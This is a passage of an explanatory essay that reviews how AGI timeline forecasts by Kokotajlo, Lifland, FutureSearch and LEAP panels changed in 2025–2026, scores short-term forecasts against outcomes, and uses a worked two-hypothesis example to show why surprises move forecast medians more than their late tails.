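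| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | 2031 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |

The range in the November update covers all its authors, whose individual figures may differ. FutureSearch's version of the model gave 2032, and adjustments then made its overall median 2033.

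Forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 more because of changes to their models than because of developments in AI. Lifland moved to 2033 in July after correcting errors in the original model and learning of a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo also cited improved models, along with slightly slower progress than expected, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Over the year, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved closer to FutureSearch's more cautious dates.

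The forecasts moved earlier again in early 2026, mainly because of new measurements of AI. The AI Futures Project added three recent models to its data and switched to METR's revised time-horizon series. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. His median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower time-horizon requirement explains a substantial part of the revision.

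The project also gave some weight to the success of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted that AI would soon automate AI research, but the project treated this as weak evidence because many others disagreed.

FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz moved his forecast by only a year, from 2032 to 2031. He mostly cited events that resembled the scenario. The US government had clashed with Anthropic over limits on military use. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and the company gave only about 40 organisations access to it. Schwarz still thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with government were real, but he was less sure how much they would slow development. The political events are weak evidence of when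 AI will outperform the best programmers, so a small revision seems reasonable.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared measures of AI progress with the values the AI 2027 scenario had given for the same dates. In February, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events it placed in 2027, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The result depends on how one combines the measures, since the February estimate was already 75% when they averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories.

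By August the AI Futures Project was forecasting slightly earlier dates with somewhat more confidence, which fits its earlier reply about narrowing. But a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not moved closer together, although the two shared a model and had discussed the same evidence for years. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The persistent gap between their medians supports Ord's view that the evidence leaves room for wide disagreement.

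### The November revision

The largest revision came less than three months later, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the probability of that much acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

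A miss this large, so soon after the forecast, suggests that the model's distribution for near-term acceleration was too narrow, too low or both, although even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a result they gave a 4% chance. The forecasts looked wide because their late tails were long, but long late tails did not make them less likely to underestimate acceleration over the next three months.

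To get new dates, the team kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave later dates, because those two speed-ups imply slower growth than in most of the simulations that matched November alone. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result deserves caution because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the team hadn't yet worked out why the model was wrong.

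Not everyone who accepted the new evidence revised their forecasts as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought people should have made much of the revision months earlier, but that some were now overreacting. Patel, whose median had been 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

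The blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to a different step. METR had measured the automation of AI research, but many people with late forecasts expect the main delay to come afterwards, because they think AI will struggle to get the data it needs to master other work. Faster AI research is not evidence against that view. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained some of the acceleration.

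These revisions were large, but most fell within the uncertainty the forecasters had already stated. Kokotajlo's medians between April 2025 and April 2026 ranged from 2028 to late 2030, all well inside his 80% interval. Someone with such a wide distribution should expect new evidence to move the median by years.

### Forecasts that have come due

No one can score a forecast of AGI's date until AGI arrives, and even then it would be a single result. Shorter-term forecasts provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts in its 2022 tournament had underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025.

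Forecasters who expected AGI early did better on some measures. At the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
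| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate overall, but the respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. They also underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create biological and similar threats. According to Epoch AI, superforecasters and biology experts had made a similar mistake in another study.

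Respondents who expected AGI-level machines after 2030 tended to forecast slower progress on benchmarks than those who expected them earlier. Their forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of results didn't show which group had the better view of AGI. Epoch AI notes that people can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ less over how fast scores will rise than over how much that brings AGI closer.

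The Forecasting Research Institute's results showed that LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts of software time horizons already looked too low before the survey closed. Experts expected horizons to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that had been METR's trend until mid-2024, but horizons had since been doubling every four months. (METR's headline trend uses tasks that AI completes half the time, not 80% of the time.) At the faster rate, horizons would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel seems to have expected a return to the older trend, and superforecasters did hardly any better than experts.

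LEAP's forecast about mathematics missed by more. In 2025 the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. A lognormal distribution fitted to the two forecasts gives about a 4% chance of success by that date and a median in the mid-2030s.

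Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. The proof counts most heavily against the second group. It is only one event, and a panel that gives 10% to many events should expect some of them to happen. But the panel also underestimated time horizons, and the tournament's participants had underestimated progress. Because these errors are all in the same direction, together they are stronger evidence than any one of them.

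The panel's forecasts have shifted towards faster progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its members twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. There is no comparable record of their forecast dates for AGI, so it isn't known whether those moved too.

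### Why surprises move medians more than tails

Early surprises are evidence about how likely a long wait is, but usually not about how long it would last. Suppose a forecaster has two hypotheses. If current methods are enough, the median wait is four years. If AGI needs something new, it is 30 years. Each hypothesis has a σ of 0.8, and the forecaster gives the short wait a 40% chance. Then AI does something that was four times as likely if current methods are enough:

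| | Before the surprise | After the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that current methods are enough | 40% | 73% |
| Median wait | 15 years | 5.8 years |
| 90th percentile | 65 years | 40 years |
| Median wait if AGI needs something new | 30 years | 30 years |

The median falls by more than 60%, while the 90th percentile falls by less than 40%. The late half of the distribution therefore becomes wider relative to the median, with the 90th percentile rising from 4.3 to 6.9 times the median. The last row doesn't change, because the forecaster learned nothing from the surprise about how long the missing idea would take to find. Someone can therefore respond to the results of 2025 and 2026 by moving their median much earlier while keeping a tail that runs for decades.

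How far the median should move depends on how much more likely the surprise was under one hypothesis than under the other. The main difficulty with using software and mathematics to forecast AGI is that early progress in them may be about equally likely under both. LEAP's superforecasters expected a 19-year gap between eight-hour software tasks and AGI. If the software milestone came two years early and the gap stayed the same, their AGI median would move only from 2047 to 2045. It would move much further if the same causes governed both stages, as Lifland argues they probably do.

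Wiblin gives several reasons not to assume that success at software tasks will carry over to other work. METR's tasks are mostly well specified, and coding is only part of AI research. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline were new to each codebase, so someone who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. At the task length where AI succeeds half the time, METR's rule of thumb is that AI always completes a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, however many times it tries. Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

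Evidence about how well AI does work with no automatic check, such as running a business, would be more useful for estimating the late tail than another record on a coding benchmark. Rapid improvement at such work would undermine one of the main reasons for expecting a long wait. Evidence for a longer tail may take years to appear. Ord suggests that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody knows how long those would take.
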